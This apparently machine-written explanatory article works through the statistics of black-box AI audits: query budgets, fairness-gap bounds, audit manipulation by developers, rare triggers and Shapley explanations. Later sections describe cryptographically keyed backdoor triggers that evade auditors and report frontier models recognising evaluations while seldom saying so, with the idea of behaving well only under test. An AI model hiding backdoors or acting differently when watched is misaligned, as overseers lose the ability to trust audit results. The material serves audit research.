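# How many queries an outside auditor needs to test a black-box AI model

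## What an outside auditor can ask, and why the answers vary

An AI audit is a structured test of a model against a stated requirement, for instance that a hiring tool treats two groups of applicants alike, or that a chatbot will not help someone build a weapon. An outside auditor is a person or organisation other than the developer who runs such a test and reports on it. Most outside auditors have only black-box access. They send inputs to the model, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program call another over the internet), read the outputs, and pay for each call. They cannot see the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or its internal activity as it computes an answer. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations work this way.

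Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set black-box access apart from grey-box access, which adds some internal information, and from white-box access, which opens up everything and lets the auditor retrain the model. The border is less tidy than the names suggest. Some commercial APIs return the probabilities behind each word, which Casper and colleagues count as grey-box. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, got such probabilities from 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider at one address.)

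One of Casper and colleagues' criticisms of black-box audits is that a model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to try them all. Every black-box audit therefore tests only a sample. How large must the sample be before the audit's conclusion stops changing, and what can an auditor still conclude from a smaller one?

### Three jobs that use up queries

A query is one input sent to the model together with the output it returns. Auditors spend queries on three rather different jobs.

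The first is explaining a single output, such as why a model rejected one loan application. A popular method is LIME, which *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes plainly. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, called perturbations, usually by deleting words if the input is text. It sends each copy to the model and records how the model's confidence changes. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The explanation is the formula's coefficients, called attributions, which show how much each word pushed the output up or down. Every altered copy requires a query. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives 25, 200 and 2,000 perturbations as the typical numbers for Kernel SHAP, a related method that divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input. These queries also take up most of the time, but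 *BayLIME* (2020) says that making fewer of them makes the explanations less consistent.

An auditor may instead want to score behaviour over many inputs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). They used 4 to 100 queries to estimate each classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. When the estimating program was reasonably large, using many queries instead of few cut the typical error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Giving the program access to the classifier's internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the fairness gap is calculated from outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see.

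The remaining job is elicitation, which means finding the most a model can do, whether that is its best performance on a hard task or its worst behaviour under pressure. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) contrasts scoring audits, which narrow the range of plausible values for some property of the whole population of inputs, with red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to make it fail), which finds as many failures as the budget allows without estimating how common they are. An average can rise or fall as results come in, but it settles, while the best result so far can only rise. A long stretch without improvement does not prove that no higher result exists.

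### What one query costs

A count of queries means little without the size of each query. Chauvin and colleagues check whether an API has changed by sending it the single letter "x" and asking for one token back (a token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one). A chatbot's answer may be hundreds of tokens long. Agents can use far more. An agent is a system in which a model plans, uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor, reads the results and continues, so it calls the model many times in a single run (one complete attempt at a task). The safety tests in *Risky-Bench* (2026) took about 20 turns and 150,000 tokens per run. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), where agents search an archive of scanned financial records, Claude Opus 5.5 used roughly 2.5 million tokens per run and Gemini 4 Argon more than 4 million.

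Nearly all of that is input, because agents typically send the whole history of the run back to the model at every round. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that agents fixing software problems used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem. The auditor also cannot know the cost in advance. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent four times on the same problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

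With 100 queries, an auditor can get 100 verdicts from a classifier, 100 answers from a chatbot, or about five agent runs as long as those in *Risky-Bench*. If the auditor wants to know how often the agent succeeds, each run counts as one data point, however many queries it used.

### Six reasons why a repeat can differ

Suppose an auditor finishes, writes down the result, and does the whole thing again. Several things may have changed.

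An explanation method draws a new random set of perturbations each time it runs. In *S-LIME* (2021), 100 repeats of LIME on the same prediction by the same model consistently selected only three features; the others varied between repeats. Using more perturbations reduces this variation, but *S-LIME* also notes that it is hard to know how many more are needed without running the repeats.

A score depends partly on which questions the auditor chose. A test set is a sample of all the questions the auditor could have asked, and a model may happen to do well on that sample. Adding new questions reduces this error, but repeating the same ones does not. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes this point by separating noise in the answers from noise in the choice of questions.

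The model's own randomness also makes its answers vary. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. The effect on a score is often small. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, gives results from three runs of each benchmark with different random seeds (the starting values that fix a program's random choices). Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point, but on one benchmark the standard deviation reached 4.2. Randomness can affect agents more. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that one different token can lead to a different search or edit, which affects everything the agent does afterwards. An auditor can average out this variation by sampling repeatedly.

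A hosted model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, where it always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to the serving hardware and software. Computers round off as they add, so the order of additions affects the last digits of a sum. That order depends on how many requests the server processes in a batch, and the batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment. Occasionally a difference in the last digits changes which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks. Thinking Machines sent one request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it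 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the arithmetic to keep the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 matched. A customer of someone else's API can't make that change and can only average over repeated requests, preferably sent at different times of day.

The fifth source of variation is the grader. Many audits use a second language model to mark the answers, and that model can be inconsistent. In a check reported in *ShellBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, an automated judge gave both a pass and a fail to six of 40 unchanged submissions. Averaging repeated marks reduces this inconsistency but does not remove a judge's habitual leniency or severity, which tends to be the larger problem. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores differed two to four times as much between judge models as between repeats by one judge. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman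 and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model of scoring, in which each judge adds a fixed offset, and proves that collecting more data shrinks the error from questions, answers and leftover noise, while the error from the judges' offsets depends only on how many of the available judges the auditor uses. Reported error bars can easily leave out this judge error. The intervals in *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching skills, cover the choice of tasks but, as the paper acknowledges, not uncertainty about the judge.

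Finally, the provider may change the model without announcing it. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and detected likely changes at several providers. Sending more queries doesn't average out such changes. Spreading the queries over weeks may make the problem worse, because the early and late answers may come from two different systems.

### How fast chance error shrinks

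For the sources that do average out, a short piece of algebra gives the rate. Let the model pass each test item with probability p, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average score is p. A pass lies 1 − p above that average and happens with probability p; a failure lies p below it and happens with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

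p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

If the auditor runs n independent items, the variances add up to n·p(1 − p) for the total number of passes. The pass rate is that total divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². This leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root brings it back to the units of the score:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is the typical distance between the sample's pass rate and the pass rate that unlimited testing would give. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends reporting it beside every score and uses 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score as the 95% confidence interval.

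If a model passes half the time, 100 queries give a standard error of √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about plus or minus 10 points. Narrowing that to plus or minus 1 point takes 1.96² × 0.25/0.01², or about 9,600 queries. Making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many queries because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries. A pass rate of 50% requires the most queries; at 90%, plus or minus 1 point takes about 3,500. The formula is misleading when the failure rate is near zero. An auditor who has seen no failures would compute a standard error of zero, and needs a different kind of bound.

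Published comparisons often report differences between models that are too small for their sample sizes to support. The top three models in *ShellBench* had pass rates around 62%, within 1.1 percentage points of one another. A gap of that size between two models would be statistically significant only with about 15,000 independent attempts per model. An auditor can reduce that number by giving both models the same questions and comparing the results question by question, because the random variation in which questions are chosen then partly cancels.

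Related results give an auditor less information than the same number of independent ones. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench, a test of agents at the command line in which each agent makes five attempts at each of 89 tasks. If all 445 attempts were independent, a pass rate of 50% would have an interval of plus or minus 4.6 points. If the five attempts at a task always had the same result, the auditor would have only 89 data points and an interval of plus or minus 10 points. The actual interval is somewhere between the two. Miller found a severe case in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent, so the test gave only as much information as about a ninth as many independent questions.

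### A stable answer can be wrong

An audit's conclusion is stable if repeating the audit gives the same answer, and correct if it matches the fact the auditor set out to establish. Repeating the audit tests only stability. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines stability precisely for explanations, as how closely two rankings of features agree when the input, model and settings stay the same but new perturbations are drawn.

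In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran several explanation methods 50 times on each input. On two of their four datasets, SHAP gave practically identical numbers every time. They also prove that a perfectly faithful method whose randomness shrinks to zero would get the top score on their measure of stability. But a top score doesn't prove that a method is faithful, since a method that always returned the same wrong numbers would get one too.

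Miller's warning about temperature is similar. Imagine a set of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and certainty. Sampled normally, the model scores two thirds on average. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets every question right on which its chance was above one half, which is three quarters of the questions. Turning the temperature down therefore gives the auditor a steadier score, but one that is about eight points too high for the model as people use it.

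A judge can distort the results even more than that. Zhu and colleagues had the small model Qwen 2.5 7B mark its own answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations marked out of 10. It gave itself 8.02, plus or minus 0.15, which tied it for first place among five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same model 5.99, plus or minus 0.23, which put it last. Using more conversations would narrow both intervals but would not close the gap between the two scores.

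Sometimes the auditor cannot establish the fact at all. Goyal and colleagues also simulated a developer who cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different, carefully chosen input. They trained detectors on up to 1,400 query points per model. When the detectors had only the model's yes-or-no predictions, they did no better than chance at telling honest responses from swapped ones, at every query budget, because a bare yes looks the same whichever input produced it. To do better, a detector would have had to learn the audited model itself. Extra queries helped only when the detectors also had the numerical score behind each prediction or access to the layers beneath it, and even then the gains mostly stopped at around 100 query points per model.

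## Mathematical limits on what a number of queries can show

The number of queries an audit needs depends largely on how common the behaviour being measured is. A gap in approval rates between two groups of loan applicants affects many of a model's decisions, so the auditor learns a little from every query. A flaw that appears on one input in 10,000 is harder to detect, because almost every query will show no problem whether or not the flaw exists. Researchers have proved limits for both cases.

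### Measuring a gap between two groups

Most of the theory of fairness audits uses demographic parity as its test case. A classifier satisfies demographic parity when it approves the same share of people in every group. The auditor measures the departure from it:

gap = (share of group A approved) − (share of group B approved).

A lender that approves 60% of men and 45% of women has an approval gap of 15 percentage points. The gap doesn't depend on whether the applicants would have repaid their loans, so the auditor needs only the model's outputs and each applicant's group to calculate it.

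The simplest method is to query n randomly chosen applicants from each group and subtract one approval rate from the other. The variances of two independent estimates add up, so the standard error of the gap is at most √(0.25/n + 0.25/n), or √(0.5/n). For a 95% interval of plus or minus t, the auditor therefore needs at most

n = 1.96² × 0.5/t² ≈ 1.92/t²

queries per group. That is about 770 per group for plus or minus 5 points, and about 19,200 for plus or minus 1 point. The cost is the same for a short formula and for a huge neural network, because the calculation makes no use of how the model works.

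Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, ask whether an auditor who knows something about the model needs fewer queries. They assume the auditor knows the hypothesis class, meaning the full set of models the company might be using, such as all linear formulas over ten features. After each answer, the auditor rules out every candidate that would have answered differently. The auditor must also know the population well enough to calculate any candidate's gap without querying the model.

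Suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score reaches some cutoff between 300 and 850, and the auditor knows this but not the cutoff. A first query with a score near 575 eliminates about half the possible cutoffs. By halving the remaining range with each query, the auditor can find the exact cutoff in ten queries, then use population statistics to calculate the gap in approval rates between two groups. Random sampling would have taken about 1,540 queries to estimate that gap to within 5 percentage points.

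For a general class, the best next question is the one whose less helpful answer leaves the least work. Writing V for the surviving candidates, Yan and Zhang define the remaining cost like this:

- Cost(V) = 0 if the gaps of all the candidates in V lie within 2t of one another.
- Otherwise, Cost(V) = 1 + min over inputs x of max over answers y of Cost(V after answer y to input x).

When the number of queries still needed reaches zero, the auditor reports the midpoint of the remaining gaps and is wrong by at most t. Yan and Zhang prove that an auditor who makes no random choices cannot guarantee the same accuracy with fewer queries. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient program can calculate the number of queries needed or even approximate it closely. Their practical substitute comes within logarithmic factors of the minimum number of queries,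 but it has to fit models from the hypothesis class repeatedly.

Yan and Zhang nearly settle how many queries an auditor needs in one realistic case, linear classifiers, which approve anyone whose weighted sum of features passes a cutoff. If each group's features follow a normal distribution, the auditor needs about d or 1/t² queries, whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. The method that uses about d queries varies one feature at a time, finds two extreme values that get opposite decisions, and repeatedly halves the interval between them to find where the decision changes.

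Their formula gives about 210 queries for estimating one group's approval rate to within 5 percentage points with ten features, and about 2,900 with 100 features. Random sampling needs about 385 in both cases. With ten features, some of the method's inputs also lie more than 6,000 standard deviations from the average, and a real lending system might well reject them.

The possible reduction in queries is smaller for more flexible models. Yan and Zhang measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. They prove that when the VC dimension is large compared with 1/t², every auditor needs on the order of 1/t² queries for some populations and models, which is about as many as random sampling needs.

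### When the owner can change the model afterwards

An accurate measurement describes the model that the auditor queried, but the company could switch to a more profitable model after passing the audit. Yan and Zhang assume that the company must keep its old answers on the inputs the auditor tried, since the auditor could easily repeat those queries. It may change its answers on any other input, as long as the new model stays within the declared hypothesis class. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate is within a tolerance t of the true value for every model the company could switch to.

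Ensuring that a company can't later change the gap in approval rates without contradicting its recorded answers can take far more queries than measuring the gap once. In an example based on one in the paper, a company always rejects group B and can treat the 1,000 members of group A however it likes. About two dozen random queries are enough to estimate the gap to within 25 percentage points with 90% confidence. But if the auditor asks about 500 members of group A and the company rejects them all, it can approve the other 500 the next day, raising the gap from zero to 50 points without contradicting any recorded answer.

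Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, worked out when clever questions help against such a company. They first take a model class so flexible that it can produce any pattern of decisions. Consider the people the auditor did not ask about. One candidate model approves all of those in group A and rejects all of those in group B, while another does the opposite. The difference between the two candidates' gaps is

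spread = 2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried).

This formula depends only on how many people the auditor queries in each group, not on which people, so no strategy can beat random sampling. Querying 10% of each group leaves a spread of 1.8 out of a possible 2. The same result applies if the auditor does not know the hypothesis class, because then every pattern of decisions remains possible.

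Real models have limited flexibility, so Godinot and colleagues extend the result to classes that can memorise any moderately sized set of answers and still predict well elsewhere, as many large modern models can. They also tested four kinds of model on three datasets, using random audits covering 10% of each. On a dataset of 22,268 people's incomes, linear models left the company little room to manipulate the audit, but the most flexible tree-based models left it almost the maximum. The effect was much milder on COMPAS, a set of 6,172 criminal justice records, and none of the models could fit arbitrary labels well on that dataset.

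These results limit what an audit can guarantee about a model's future behavior. Measuring the model as it is today by random sampling still takes the same number of queries. The results also assume a single audit. An auditor who can return unannounced with a fresh random sample can measure the new gap with the usual number of queries, and the company cannot prepare for questions it has not seen. Godinot and colleagues hope instead that regulators will get more than black-box access.

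### What richer answers can save

An owner might also return an explanation with each decision. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how many queries this saves when the auditor wants to know whether a model uses a particular feature at all, such as an applicant's sex. Without explanations, the auditor can send pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature until a pair gets different outcomes. If a fraction r of all pairs do, the number of pairs needed is proportional to 1/r.

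The savings depend heavily on the type of explanation. A counterfactual explanation gives the closest input that would have received the opposite decision. For a linear classifier, the shortest path across the decision boundary is parallel to the model's weight vector. If the counterfactual leaves the applicant's sex unchanged, the weight on sex is zero, so a single query can show whether the model uses sex. An anchor explanation gives a region around the input in which the decision stays the same. In the worst case, this region extends away from the boundary and adds no information beyond the decision itself. In an experiment on census income data, typical anchors cut the number of queries needed to learn the model by more than half.

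For decision trees, the explanation is the list of tests that led to the decision. In the worst case, the auditor needs about as many queries as the tree has nodes, but on a credit-default dataset, a tree with 1,030 nodes took 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random pairs. On the census data, a tree with 188 nodes took 11 queries on average, compared with 248 for random pairs.

These results assume that the explanations are honest. Yadav and colleagues point out that if the owner uses a different model to produce both the answers and the explanations, the auditor cannot detect this. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can check them, but checking an anchor to within a margin r takes about 1/r² samples. Testing random pairs takes only about 1/r, so an auditor who distrusts the owner should ignore the anchors and test pairs.

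The newest theoretical work deals with more than two groups. The number of queries needed for direct sampling grows with the number of groups. With eight groups and a margin of 5 points, it is about 6,200, before any allowance for comparing all 28 pairs of groups. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a query in which the auditor submits one person from each group at once and the owner returns only the differences between the model's decisions about them. The auditor then learns the pattern of these differences without learning the rest of the model.

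Ajarra and Basu show that the number of queries an auditor needs depends on what they call the inter-group star number. This is the length of the longest list of rivals to one possible pattern of differences, where each rival departs from that pattern on a single combination of people. To eliminate every rival, the auditor has to check every one of those combinations. Ajarra and Basu prove upper and lower bounds on the query count in terms of the star number and a second measure of the class's richness. These bounds address a question Yan and Zhang left open about how to choose queries by their bearing on fairness alone. Ajarra and Basu also show that in some cases the star number is finite for the differences but infinite for the model itself, so the auditor can learn about the bias with far fewer queries than it would take to learn about the model.

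In practice the gain may be modest. Each of their queries contains k people, so it amounts to k ordinary queries, and the owner has to build a special interface for it. On COMPAS with a linear model, their method estimated the gap with an error of about 0.00002 and Yan and Zhang's with about 0.00005, a difference too small to matter to a regulator.

Their method for dishonest owners assumes that the owner falsifies each answer with a probability below one half, and that similar inputs usually get the same honest answer. The auditor replaces each question with many similar ones and takes the most common response. For an audit of 1,000 questions at 95% confidence, their formula requires 34 variants of each question if a single response is wrong 10% of the time, and 530 if it is wrong 40% of the time.

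### What a clean record proves

Suppose the auditor is testing for something that should never happen, such as a chatbot giving instructions for a nerve agent, and finds no failures in n tests. The standard error isn't useful here, so the auditor instead works out which failure rates could plausibly have produced that result.

If the true failure rate is p, each independent test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

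(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes 100 out of 100 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3%. If it passes 1,000 out of 1,000, the bound is about 0.3%. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so it shrinks faster than the standard error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Even so, a model that handles a million conversations a day could fail in 3,000 of them and still have about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

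The rule holds only if the auditor draws the tests independently and at random from the inputs that matter. A thousand rewordings of one request are not a thousand independent tests. The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If the grader misses half of them, a run with no recorded failures limits only the rate of failures the grader can detect, so the bound on the rate of all failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

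Failures can also be rare among the answers to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) examined 313 harmful requests and found that for some of them, a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. An auditor who tries each request once will almost certainly miss those. The paper uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a second model that misbehaves more often, then weights each answer by how likely it is under each model to correct for the difference. This needs far fewer samples, but calculating the weights requires the audited model's probability for each answer, which strict black-box access does not provide.

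*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the chance of harm, which complements the maximum given by the 3/n rule. Once the beginning of an answer is harmful, every continuation of it is harmful too, so a program can search for such beginnings and add up their probabilities. The total is a valid minimum however the program chooses where to search. But this method too needs information from inside the model.

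### How long it takes to hit a trigger

The same algebra tells an auditor how many tests to plan. A trigger is a kind of input on which a model behaves badly although it behaves well on others. Let e be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, and let h be the chance of missing it that the auditor will accept. The probability that n random tests all miss is (1 − e)ⁿ, which is never more than exp(−ne). Setting exp(−ne) equal to h and solving for n gives

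n = ln(1/h)/e.

If a trigger appears in one input in 10,000 and the auditor wants a 95% chance of catching it, the chance of missing it, h, is 0.05. Since ln(1/h) is about 3.0, the auditor needs about 30,000 queries. A 99% chance takes about 46,000. The first hit takes 10,000 queries on average, but an auditor who stops there has a 37% chance of having missed the trigger. If the model misbehaves on only half of the inputs that contain the trigger, these query counts double.

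For a classifier, 30,000 queries may be cheap. For agents it is another matter: 30,000 runs of the length reported in *Risky-Bench*, at 150,000 tokens each, would use 4.5 billion tokens. (A later section looks at attempts to forecast rare behaviour from a small sample.)

### Srivastava's four results

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses this rule in a broader argument about what happens when a trigger is rare in tests but common in use. A developer can cause this mismatch innocently, for example by testing a self-driving car almost entirely in dry weather and then selling it to someone who lives in a snowy region.

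Srivastava scores harm from 0 to 1, and the auditor wants to estimate the average harm in real use. The unsafe model gives the same outputs as a safe one on every input without the trigger. As before, e is the trigger's frequency in the tests. D is its frequency in real use, which is larger. Srivastava writes L for the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it.

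**The passive bound.** Srivastava first considers an auditor who draws n test inputs at random. Whatever formula this auditor uses, its expected error on at least one of two possible models is no less than

(D × L/4) × (1 − e)ⁿ.

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that differs from it only on the trigger:

1. With probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ, none of the n tests contains the trigger. The auditor then sees the same answers from both models and has to give the same estimate for both.
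2. The true harm of the two models differs by at least D × L. A single number cannot be close to both values, so the estimate is at least D × L/2 away from one of them.
3. Now let a coin toss decide which model the auditor receives. Half the time it will be the one for which the estimate is far off.
4. Multiplying the three quantities gives an average error of at least (1 − e)ⁿ × D × L/2 × 1/2, which is the bound. The error on the worse of the two models cannot be smaller than the average over both.

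Suppose a trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 but in one real input in ten, and always causes the maximum harm. The true answer is either 0% or 10%, and after 1,000 tests the bound on the error is about 2.3 percentage points. After 30,000 tests the bound falls to about 0.1 points, because the auditor will very probably have hit the trigger by then. A hit proves that the flaw exists, but the auditor still needs data on real use to find out how often users will run into it.

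**The adaptive bound.** Perhaps an auditor could do better by choosing each query in the light of earlier answers. Srivastava blocks this by scattering the trigger at random. In the construction, a hash function (a rule that turns each input into a number that looks random) assigns every possible input a value between 0 and 1, and the trigger consists of all inputs with a value below e. The values of any n inputs are independent of one another, so earlier answers reveal nothing about where the trigger lies. Every new query has the same probability e of hitting it, however cleverly the auditor picks, and n queries together have at most a probability of n × e. The resulting lower bound on the error is

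(e × L/4) × (1 − ne).

This bound is much weaker than the passive bound because it has the small number e in place of D. In the example above, after 1,000 queries, it guarantees only that the error is at least about 0.002 percentage points. Srivastava explains that the bound is weak because a trigger scattered at random over all inputs is, on average, just as rare in real use as in the tests. The theorem shows that adaptive questions cannot find such a trigger any faster, but not that an adaptive auditor would overlook a large danger.

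Srivastava uses a secret cryptographic key to make a trigger that is common in use but unguessable without the key. Each input has two parts, and the trigger fires when the first part equals a scrambling function applied to the second. Anyone with the key can unscramble a first part to find the second part that matches it. In real use every input is a matching pair, so the trigger always fires and D is 1. An auditor who guesses at random without the key will practically never produce a matching pair. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, no auditor without the key and with realistic computing power can tell the unsafe model from a safe one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

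The proof requires that the auditor cannot run the scrambling function, even in the easy direction. Otherwise the auditor could make a matching pair by picking any second part and scrambling it. The proof also requires that the auditor never sees an input from real use. Every such input fires the trigger, so replaying one from the company's logs would expose the model. The theorem applies to a deliberate backdoor whose users keep the password secret, but has little bearing on flaws that ordinary training leaves by accident.

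**The white-box sample size.** Srivastava's last result gives the auditor a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and judges whether the trigger is active. Its quality g is the share of triggers it recognises, plus the share of harmless inputs it correctly passes, minus 1. To estimate the harm in real use to within r, with a probability of error of at most h, Srivastava says that it is enough to have

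18/(g² × r²) × ln(12/h)

inputs from real use and as many from the tests. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, that comes to about 62,000 of each. The trigger's frequency in the tests does not appear in the formula, which Srivastava takes as a sign that access to the internals gets around the black-box limits.

I would put that down to the data instead.

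An auditor who has a random sample of inputs from real use can send them to the model and grade the answers without a probe. About 740 queries then give the same margin and confidence, by a standard inequality that Srivastava also uses. The 62,000 figure is also doubtful, because the proof applies a bound for the whole sample to averages over only the inputs that the probe flags, and the tests may include very few of those.

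### How far the worst cases apply

Srivastava states that the bounds concern worst cases and do not imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. Real models tend to treat similar inputs similarly, so a failure on one prompt usually means that similar prompts fail too. The hash construction removes this regularity, which normally helps an auditor, by scattering the triggers so that a failure on one prompt does not indicate failures on similar ones.

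Auditors can narrow their search by reading user complaints, trying attacks that worked on earlier models, and considering who will use the product. If this leads them to a category of inputs in which the trigger appears once in 100 instead of once in 10,000, the number of queries needed falls from 30,000 to 300. However, a clean result then covers only that category.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that needs only prompts and responses. It searches for the regions of prompt space where a behaviour is most severe and estimates how probable that behaviour is under a reference distribution of prompts. It succeeded on ten open-weight models and two frontier models (among the most capable available). The behaviour was excessive use of computing resources, which varies by degree, so a search can presumably use prompts that cause some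 excess to find prompts that cause more. If a model behaves completely normally until a trigger is activated, a search has no partial effects to follow.

The absence of a test, however, may be a common trigger in practice. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognise when someone is evaluating them. In UK government tests described in *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

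A model that recognises a test may still behave as usual. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they suspected a test behaved much as they otherwise would. That is only partly reassuring if models seldom voice their suspicions. If a model always behaved well when it recognised a test, and it recognised 80% of tests, only one query in five would show its ordinary behaviour, so an auditor would need 150,000 queries instead of 30,000. If it recognised every test, no number of queries would be enough.

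## Proved bounds on the model calls a Shapley explanation needs

Auditors often explain a single output with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a team game fairly among the players. In an explanation, the players are the features of the input, such as income and savings or the words of a prompt, and the winnings are the model's output. Computing exact Shapley values usually takes far too many queries, so auditors estimate them from a sample. Since 2024, researchers have proved how many queries are enough for several standard estimators.

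### A worked example with eight queries

Suppose a model scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 using their income, savings and job tenure. One applicant scores 78, while a typical applicant, called the baseline, scores 30. To hide a feature, the auditor replaces the applicant's value with the baseline's. Each of the three features can be shown or hidden, so there are eight combinations, and each takes one query.

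| Features showing | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Income | 54 |
| Savings | 36 |
| Tenure | 30 |
| Income and savings | 72 |
| Income and tenure | 60 |
| Savings and tenure | 36 |
| All three | 78 |

Showing income adds 24 points when the other two features are hidden. It adds 36 if savings are already showing, 30 if tenure is, and 42 if both are. The Shapley value averages the gains for each number of features already showing, then averages those results. For income, the average of 24, 33 (the mean of 36 and 30) and 42 is 33 points. The same calculation gives 12 points for savings and 3 for tenure. The three values add up to 48, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. Tenure adds nothing on its own, but its value is above zero because it adds 6 points whenever income is showing.

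In general, let n be the number of features and v(S) the model's output when only the features in the set S are showing. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the values add up to the total, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, interchangeable features get equal values, and the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each.

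The Shapley formula uses all 2ⁿ combinations of n features. Ten features take 1,024 queries, which may be feasible. Fifty features take about 1.1 quadrillion, or some 36,000 years at a thousand queries per second. Faster exact methods exist for decision trees, but they require access to the tree itself, which a black-box auditor does not have. Averaging over 100 typical applicants as baselines, instead of using one, takes 100 queries per combination. The counts below assume a single baseline and a model that always gives the same output for the same input.

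Shapley values can be estimated because almost every combination of features has very little weight. With 50 features, a single set of 25 has a weight of less than one quadrillionth in any feature's Shapley value.

### How Kernel SHAP estimates the values

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, turns the problem into a regression:

1. Query the full input and the baseline. The difference is the total that the attributions must add up to.
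2. Pick a group size s at random, with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), then pick a random group of s features.
3. Show those features, hide the others and query the model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts each score as the baseline score plus the attributions of the features showing. The best attributions are the ones that add up to the right total and make the squared prediction errors as small as possible.

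If the auditor could query every group and weight each by its probability in step 2, the fitted attributions would be exactly the Shapley values. LIME also fits a linear formula to altered inputs, but its usual weights do not produce Shapley values. The sampling draws very small and very large groups much more often than mid-sized ones. With 50 features, about 11% of the draws show a single feature and another 11% hide a single feature, while fewer than 1% show exactly 25.

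Two refinements improve the estimates without adding queries. The first is paired sampling, in which the auditor queries each group together with its complement, the group of all the other features. In the loan example, the linear formula predicts 30 + 33 = 63 for income alone and 45 for savings and tenure, both 9 points above the actual scores. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels this shared error, so the difference, 54 − 36 = 18, exactly equals 33 − 12 − 3. A second pair, savings against income and tenure, gives another exact equation. These two equations and the known total of 48 are enough to find all three values from six queries.

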